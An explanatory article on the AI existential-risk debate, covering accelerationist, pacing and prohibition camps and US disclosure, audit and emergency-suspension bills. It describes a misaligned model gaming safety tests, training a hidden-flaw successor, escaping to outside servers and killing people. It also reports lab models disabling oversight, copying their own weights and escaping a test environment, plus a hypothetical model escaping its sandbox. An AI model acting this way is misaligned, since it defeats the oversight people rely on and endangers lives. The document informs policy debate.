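# AI existential risk and acceleration: the political dispute over immediate, forceful regulation

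## What is the dispute over AI risk and regulation about?

The dispute over AI risk and regulation is about whether, how strictly, and how soon governments should restrain the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some people believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and that governments must impose strong rules now. Others believe that companies should build AI faster and that strong rules would do more harm than the technology. Newspapers call the two camps "doomers" and "boosters". Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls the warning nonsense. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) also describes a cautious middle group, mostly large companies such as Google and Microsoft.

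Both nicknames are derogatory. "Extinction-focused" is a fairer term for people whose main reason for limiting AI is the chance that it ends or disempowers humanity. An "accelerationist" wants companies to develop and deploy AI faster, with few or no new legal limits.

### Frontier models and the fear of losing control

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. "General" means that one model can write prose, write software and operate a computer. Engineers produce this behaviour through a training process that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well, rather than by programming it line by line. Developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,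 Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that makes no policy recommendations.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It can fail in ways that nobody notices during training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned to go there instead of to the coin, and during training both earned the same score. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

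The worry about AI grows with its capability, and in particular with the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general.) Many people expect superintelligence, if it comes, to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that each generation could then build the next faster than humans could. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, and the figure doesn't show how much of the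 decision-making Claude does.

In one scenario for how a capable model could cause mass death, a company sets a model to work on AI research, with wide access to its computers and few people checking the output, because a rival is doing the same. The model's goal differs slightly from the intended one, as the coin-seeking agent's did. It behaves well whenever it detects a test, so safety evaluations find no problem. It helps to train a successor with the same flaw and more skill at hiding it. Eventually a copy reaches outside servers where nobody can switch it off. It can then acquire money and laboratory services, and people who try to stop it are obstacles to its goal. If by then it can design pathogens as well as current models can find flaws in software, it has a way to kill them. In another ending, which also involves no hatred of people, automated factories and data centres multiply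 until they cover the continents and crowd humanity out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes this second ending.

Every link in that chain is open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues say a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Researchers had seen partial evidence of the first two in laboratories. Models had disabled simulated oversight and distinguished tests from real use, and in at least one study a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. Bengio and colleagues' report still concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. However, its evidence stops in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI disclosed that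 its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November 2026 *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compared 13 frontier models in contained simulations where a model could pursue harmful objectives while evading monitoring. A score built from cheaper, narrower tests correlated closely with the failure rates (0.84), and capability alone did not explain the differences between models. The researchers call this an early signal of a failure that has not yet fully materialised, which seems right because they measured it in simulation.

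An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part of the definition matters because people could permanently lose control of AI and still survive, marginalised in a world they no longer run, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out. A catastrophe also doesn't require misaligned AI, because people could deliberately use AI to cause harm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

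### Three questions that people argue about as one

The dispute involves three questions. The question of technical risk is how likely AI systems are to cause severe harm, and by what route, whatever anyone decides to do about it. The policy question is what governments and companies should do. The legitimacy question is who may make that decision, and by what procedure, so that the people bound by it have reason to accept it.

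Public arguments about AI usually combine a belief about its danger with a course of action and an assumption about who will be in charge of that action. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two such narratives that have driven American policy for four years. In the first, AI might escape human control, so the world must slow down together. In the second, AI is a race against China, so the United States must speed up alone. A person can easily accept one part of either narrative without accepting the rest.

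Suppose a legislature is debating a bill that would require a government licence to train any AI model above a certain size. Ruth and Omar both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten. Ruth opposes the licence because she expects it to push development into countries with laxer rules, and she thinks the legislature should decide. Omar wants the president to impose the licence immediately by decree. Lena thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, but she wants the licence to reassure a public that might otherwise block every new data centre. Like Ruth, she thinks the legislature should decide. Each pair agrees on only one of three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, whether to require a licence, and who should decide.

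Researchers in the field known as AI ethics favour regulation, but *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* notes that many of them think the speed of AI progress is overstated and dismiss human-level AI as science fiction or a scam. They can support the same bill as people focused on extinction while rejecting their reasons for it. In *The End of the AI Binary*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) accepts that the newest models could let unskilled attackers carry out extensive cyberattacks, and wants the government to vet models before release. Yet Frazier also argues that the president has no legal basis for imposing such vetting, and that Congress would have to pass a new law.

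People also disagree about policy because they disagree about whether regulators would do a good job. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes a growing divide between people who trust government to write workable rules and people who expect those rules to stifle startups and protect incumbents. When rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, it is called regulatory capture. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigns against strict AI rules, so the account comes from a participant in the dispute. The observation still holds up, since someone can take the danger seriously and doubt that a licensing agency would reduce it.

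### What "immediate" and "forceful" add

Forceful regulation means binding rules that let a public authority block, delay or reverse the training or release of a model. A duty to publish safety test results is also regulation and may be useful, but it can't stop a model by itself. A voluntary promise does even less. Two US government actions in June 2026 illustrate the difference between a request and a binding rule. The Internet Governance Project recounts that an executive order asked companies to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly stated that it did not require a license. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

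Calling for "immediate" regulation takes a side in what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. How long it seems safe to wait depends on how close one thinks the danger is, and anyone who believes that human-level AI is not imminent has little reason to hurry. Before the summer of 2026, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, could say that the notion of imminent human-level AI was "effectively proven wrong", as quoted in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

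How forceful regulation should be and how soon it should start are separate questions, so someone can want strong rules later. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, comes close to this position. It says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, whereas a pause halts the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until developers meet set conditions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes the letter's phrase to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

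Mowshowitz complains that the letter's opponents tend to ignore the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. The signatories differed on whether a slowdown was necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when one would be, but called it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow down. Both could sign the letter as worded. By one count, the signatures amounted to about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the signatories included chief scientists and company founders.

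A person can also want weak rules now. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signatory, would start with stronger transparency about how companies train frontier models and use them internally, because the public cannot make democratic decisions without that information. Wanting immediate and forceful rules doesn't require a focus on extinction. Frazier, who wants AI to spread widely and fast, calls for mandatory vetting because of the state of computer security in hospitals, banks and water systems.

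### The dispute since 2023

- **March 2023:** An open letter organised by the physicist Max Tegmark called for six months without training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported.
- **May 2023:** Anthropic's chief executive was among the signatories of a one-sentence statement that, in the words The Public's Radio quotes, acknowledged the "risk of extinction from AI".
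- **October 2023:** The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the best-known accelerationist reply.
- **2025:** The Trump administration rescinded Biden-era AI policies and announced a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a turn that Frazier summarises.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios.
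- **July 2026:** A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier".
- **September 2026:** A researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI quit with a public warning of imminent mass death, which Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, credits with starting weeks of headlines.

### Why most of the evidence is American

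Most of the companies in the dispute are American, and so are most of the people arguing about them. Fist and Khan count signatories from every US frontier company on the July letter, which is addressed to the US government. That government also has unusual reach abroad. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models, customers in other countries lost access too. Internal documents, employee letters, lawsuits, polls and campaign spending therefore accumulate faster in the United States than anywhere else.

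This skews the picture in at least two ways. First, some of the fiercest American arguments are over whether the president, Congress or the states may act, a question that comes from the US Constitution and need not arise elsewhere. Second, American rules cannot cover every frontier model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the Internet Governance Project calls the world's largest open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run it. Neither the developer nor a regulator in Washington can recall such a model after its release.

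## Which positions lie between full acceleration and a ban?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) noted that online debate about existential risk had begun to turn tribal by early 2025. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. People there use it for almost anyone who wants to slow something down, so it reveals little about what that person believes. At least seven positions are in circulation, and they are easiest to compare on four points: how likely their holders think severe harm is, what they value most, what they want from government, and which text sets out their case.

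### The accelerationists

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist. Two months later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive a politics from thermodynamics. They argue that physics favours arrangements of matter that capture and consume usable energy. In their account, living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better, and markets do it too by moving resources to whoever finds a use for them. They also argue that regulation slows the growth of civilisation because it reduces variety, and more varied populations adapt faster. They value that growth above everything else, in whatever form it comes, and profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".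 They want government to leave new technology to the market.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives no estimate of technical risk. It does address the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious life, saying that evolution would select against such machines. The e/acc argument has two weak steps. First, nothing in physics obliges people to help along whatever physics favours. A reader's comment under the *Notes* illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. Second, the point about variety assumes that failures die out while the rest of the population survives and adapts, which could not happen if a failure killed everyone. By 2026 the movement was "for the most part, dead", according to *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026).

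In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) gives similar advice on economic grounds. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that technology is the only one left because populations are levelling off and resources are limited. He wants markets to direct technology because no central planner can know what millions of buyers and sellers know. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. He also argues that if AI would prevent deaths, slowing it lets people die, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

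Andreessen values abundance for human beings. He would like there to be 50 billion of them, and he insists that the machinery of technology and markets "works for us". Verdon is indifferent to whether it does. Andreessen asserts that people will always be the masters of technology, and he treats AI like any earlier tool. He lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemy ideas, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) observed that he mentions regulation only to name "regulatory capture" as another enemy, so he implies, rather than states, that government should stay out. Nordhaus's figure supports less of the argument than Andreessen claims, because it describes how innovators and customers divide the gains from an innovation, while the dispute over AI is about harm to people who are neither.

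Acceleration for national advantage needs an active government. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", followed in July. It recommends fewer rules, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. Its supporters value American leadership most. They doubt that AI will escape human control but take its use by adversaries seriously, and the plan recommends government testing of frontier models for national security risks. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no leading model had improved itself fast enough to leave its rivals behind. Two months later, he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory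 capture through fear-mongering.

Officials who hold this view will use state power when they think the national interest requires it. Frazier recounts that White House staff pressured state legislators who were considering AI laws. In June 2026, the same administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. Followers of Andreessen have some reason to be uncomfortable with both actions.

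### Normal technology and defensive acceleration

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI is a special case. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), they compare it to electricity, which factories took about 40 years to exploit fully because owners had to rebuild their plants around it. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades for the same reason, however quickly the models improve. They also expect people to keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They place the most value on resilience, a society's ability to absorb many kinds of failure. They ask government for stronger defences, incident reporting and better evidence about how people use AI. They oppose limits on who may build powerful models, arguing that such limits concentrate the technology in a few hands and create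 single points of failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. Rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't refute this, because their claim is about adoption. The claim is harder to defend for AI research, because a company can automate its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Anthropic had Claude writing most of its code within a few years. If research also speeds up, slow adoption elsewhere would offer much less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

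Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, takes the danger of extinction seriously and still calls himself a techno-optimist. His essay "My Techno-Optimism" (November 2023) proposes "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The most important of these is "differential", which means that people should speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. He values freedom from concentrated power, whether a government, a company or a machine holds it. Buterin and Verdon debated on the a16z crypto show in 2026 (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*), and one question was whether anyone can steer acceleration.

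Funding defence will not be enough if advanced AI helps attackers more than defenders, for example by making pathogens much easier to design than to stop. As a fallback, Buterin proposed in a January 2025 follow-up to start with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, to create the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Few self-described accelerationists of any kind would give a public authority that much power.

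### Pacing and prohibition

Amodei of Anthropic wants binding oversight and a slower pace. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. He also expects enormous benefits, and his long 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes cured diseases and an end to poverty. "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) defines his present position. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, summarises it as a call to coordinate to slow AI progress. In a sequel that November, Amodei asks for outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. He wants to get the benefits without losing control, which makes sense only if a company can identify the dangerous step before taking it.

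Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). On the book's website, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they deny that any team using methods like today's could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They call even the more cautious companies, including Anthropic, "still reckless". If they are right, it would be pointless to favour the most responsible developer, because the danger comes from the method. They put survival first and ask governments for an international treaty that stops the work everywhere.

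Other supporters of a halt can be much less certain of disaster. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The statement does not call for restrictions on existing AI. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 5% could sign it, because a 5% risk is already a lot to impose on people who have not agreed to it.

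### People whom a single line misplaces

Some of the strongest supporters of regulation don't fit on a line from acceleration to prohibition. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's researchers want technology to follow community needs, and they defend a right to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued in its 2025 report "Artificial Power" that the main problem is the power AI gives a few companies over workers and the public. Both groups want strong rules against present harms such as surveillance, exploited labour and discrimination, and they distrust talk of extinction. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, calls superintelligence hypothetical in its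 position paper and warns against treating it as inevitable.

Some people distrust the executives' motives, because saying that their product could kill everyone advertises its power and draws attention away from what it does today. Alexander replies that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. The evidence supports his view that the warnings are sincere. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, records that Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. But even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other subjects, and Alexander's argument doesn't rebut that complaint.

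Doubt about superintelligence can also be a reason to favour restraint. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would affect only the scaling of giant language models, while work on systems that study proteins or drive cars would continue because they have little to do with those models. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, objects to private companies holding such power whether or not extinction is likely.

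On the right, religious and populist opponents often make similar demands for different reasons. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump supporting AI tools that cure disease and opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the Statement on Superintelligence alongside left-wing figures and AI scientists. Sun describes a wider coalition that includes social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, labour unions worried about jobs, environmentalists fighting data centres and defenders of states' rights. Its members agree that a small elite is forcing AI on everyone else, but they don't share a view of technical risk, and many object to AI for reasons that don't depend on one. Someone has thrown a petrol bomb at Altman's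 house, and someone has shot at the home of a politician who backed a data centre. Sun attributes the escalation to people having no other way to bargain over AI.

### A comparison of three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three of these outlooks using one text from each: MIRI's "The Problem" (2025) for extinction-focused opinion, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationism, and DAIR's "Research Philosophy" (2022) for critical scholarship. It examines each text's vision of the future, its picture of the social order, the role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. The aim is to identify "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff for shared pictures of a desirable future that come to shape institutions.

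The three texts disagree widely, including about who should act. MIRI's staff look to centrally coordinated international action, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR's researchers to affected communities. However, Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same structure in all three. Each presents the future as fixed unless people take the one course its writers prefer. Without that course, MIRI's staff expect extinction and DAIR's researchers expect entrenched inequality. Andreessen expects prosperity if the market is left alone and stagnation if it isn't. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows the choices policymakers consider, and they recommend experiments, monitoring of actual harms and frequent revision.

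The contrast over who should act is the more secure finding. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot and acknowledge that three texts cannot represent three movements, and DAIR's text is mostly about how to conduct research fairly. "Deterministic" also seems too strong for MIRI, because "We will die unless we stop" is a conditional forecast that, true or false, leaves the decision with people. Oldenburg and Papyshev raise the main objection to their own remedy, that learning from incidents fails if the first serious incident is final. They answer that most AI failures so far have been observable and correctable, as early nuclear accidents were, but they leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

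### Would some people accept being replaced?

All the positions so far, with the partial exception of Verdon's, assume that humans should continue to exist. Successionists disagree. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of them as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct.

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, charges that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, counting everyone's equally. If AIs can feel and engineers can copy them by the trillion, their total happiness could outweigh that of eight billion people. This reasoning assumes that AIs have experiences, that those experiences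 would be good, and that adding new happy beings can make up for losing existing ones. A utilitarian may reject any of these assumptions.

There is good evidence that some prominent people hold successionist views. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and formerly a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The evidence about Google's co-founder Larry Page comes from other people's recollections. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution" at a party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats this remark and also names Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humankind.

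By most accounts, the view is rare. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls it a niche position with influential believers, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the same newspaper that few people hold it. Sun's reporting comes closest to Hendrycks's charge. One person at a conference told her he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show. Another influential figure said he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what happens to humans next year. Sun calls such attitudes "successionist-lite" but doesn't think they are common inside the AI labs. Her conversations were off the record, so nobody can check who these people are or what they control.

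Hendrycks's stronger suggestion, that such beliefs might lead a company to gamble with extinction, has much less support. Neither Sutton nor Page is known to have steered a safety decision at a frontier company on these grounds. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion among effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good and in which utilitarian ideas are common), one commenter objected that the movement is almost obsessed with preventing extinction. Another pointed out that even a successionist would need to solve alignment first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and have no reason to make anyone happy, including AIs. That is a good argument against successionists who want to move quickly, but it is less reassuring about those willing to wait until alignment is solved.

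Torres, who writes with Gebru against what they regard as Silicon Valley's dominant ideology, thinks the label "successionism" exempts too many people from criticism. Torres argues that many who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves, such as uploaded minds. Whether that counts as extinction depends on whether an uploaded person is still the same person, which engineering cannot settle.

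### Two axes instead of one

The table separates beliefs about risk from support for public control. The rows cover only existential risk, so someone in the top row may still think AI is harmful in other ways.

| Belief about existential risk | Little new public control | Selective control | Strong public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote or too speculative** | Andreessen; Vance and Sacks in 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor; the Trump administration since mid-2026 | Gebru and DAIR; AI Now Institute; AlgorithmWatch; Newport |
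| **Substantial** | Verdon and Sutton, who would accept replacement | Buterin | Amodei; PauseAI; many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence |
| **Near certain without a halt** | | | Yudkowsky and Soares |

Some placements in the table are rough. Verdon's row is inferred from his indifference to the biological form. The right-hand column puts Amodei beside PauseAI, although he wants to keep building AI and PauseAI's members want him to stop. Still, a person's row doesn't determine their column. Gebru and Andreessen, for example, both dismiss the risk of extinction but disagree about almost every rule.

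Altman has changed his position on regulation more often than his view of the danger. He has warned of catastrophe since before OpenAI existed. In May 2023 he told the Senate that a federal agency should license powerful models, but two years later he told it that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Axios. The considerable changes in commercial and political circumstances over those years probably explain his shifts better than any new belief about the danger.

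Amodei moved toward stricter regulation. In June 2025 he asked Congress for a transparency standard, and by November 2026 he wanted a power to block training. His position is still hard to place in the table because he helps create the risk he describes. He justifies this by arguing that it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that argument outright.

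Elon Musk is the hardest person to place in the table. He signed the March 2023 letter for a six-month pause, launched his own AI company the same year, supported a California safety bill in 2024 and, like Altman, backed the 2026 slowdown. Then in October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post that appears in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Many readers thought Musk was welcoming the replacement of humans, though one flippant sentence is weak evidence. If they were right, his fear of AI is easier to reconcile with his hurry to build it, and the table would need a third axis for views on whether replacement is bad.

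Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. But in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), and joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

Frazier declared in May 2026 that the two-camp picture had collapsed, when the White House was reportedly considering a review of models before release and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to drug approval. He is right that the government's position had shifted, but it shifted only over cybersecurity. Officials who had dismissed safety rules began to want some because new models could find and exploit software flaws, and there was no sign that these officials had come to fear extinction. Frazier also defines the camps as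 people who want rapid release and people who want extensive testing first, which leaves out the positions at the edges of the table. Testing models for hacking skills doesn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the training stopped, and it doesn't help someone whom a face-recognition system has misidentified.

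## What would forceful regulation require of AI developers?

The proposals differ mainly in how much they let the company decide. The mildest require a developer to publish its safety plans and report accidents. Stronger ones require outside audits, let a government block a release, or make the developer slow down. The strongest prohibit training more capable models. Disclosure and audits alone are not forceful regulation, and American law on frontier models consists mostly of disclosure. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown, *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported "no new laws".

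| Degree of force | Main texts | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | California and New York have enacted theirs; the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026 | No |
| **Independent audit** | Great American AI Act draft; FRONTIER Act | The core of the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed | Only in an emergency, under the FRONTIER Act |
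| **Power to block** | Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | A company proposal | Yes, before or after release |
| **Speed limits** | Amodei's five principles of November 2026 | An outline | Yes, including during training |
| **Prohibition** | Statement on Superintelligence; draft treaty from MIRI | A petition and a model text | Yes, before training starts |

If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

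To compare the proposals, imagine a company called Halden that earns $2 billion a year and has spent $6 billion on AI development over the past three years. On 1 February it finishes training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), and it plans to release the model on 1 March. In tests, the model gave novices useful help with making a dangerous virus, although filters in the release version block nearly all such requests. The model also got out of its test environment once and reached other company computers, without hurting anyone.

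### Disclosure in the states

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, went beyond disclosure. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut these models down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither the shutdown requirement nor the ban on risky releases.

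The New York and Illinois texts follow SB 53 closely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each frontier model, including their risk assessments, by the day it is released. Large developers, which in California means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and make decisions about internal use. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

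Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours under the New York and Illinois measures. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. It was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, but by late July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors listed it among the state laws their bill would displace.

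Under SB 53, Halden could publish its documents and release the model on 1 March as planned. It might not have to report the escape, because the state definitions of an incident mostly require actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Halden's main legal risk would come from breaking its own promises, since SB 53 penalises a large developer that departs from its published framework. If Halden had promised never to release a model with this much skill in biology, releasing this one could cost it $1 million, which is 0.05% of its annual revenue.

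In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic supported disclosure laws, which impose only light duties, because it was still unclear what form the risks would take. Detailed rules written too early, he argues, might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later, and by June he thought that evidence had arrived.

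### Independent audits

Auditors can check whether a company keeps the promises in its published framework. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before its formal introduction. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and every six months after that. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these auditors would see unredacted documents and judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate for its catastrophic risks. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could order extra audits after an incident. Fines would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

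The draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. A richly funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained a frontier model and owed nothing. The sponsors closed that gap in the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that they drew from the draft and introduced on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. The bill has three tiers:

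- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months must register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment. Only about five companies are this large.

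Halden falls into the middle tier. It would have to report the escape within 72 hours, because the FRONTIER Act counts loss of control of a model as an incident even when nobody is harmed. The audit would not delay the release, because an auditor examines the company's practices once a year and doesn't clear each model. The audit could come months after 1 March.

The FRONTIER Act also provides for forceful regulation, but only in emergencies. If the Secretary of Commerce finds in writing that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. A company that disobeys could owe $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

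The weak point is how the Secretary would learn of an emergency. Verification organizations must alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they find such a risk, but only the largest companies have to retain one, so nobody would have that duty at Halden. Halden's own incident report would need to give little more than the date, why the event qualified and whether it involved internal use, and the bill gives officials no power to demand further documents. The government might therefore have to decide whether to suspend the model based only on a short report.

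### Power to block a release

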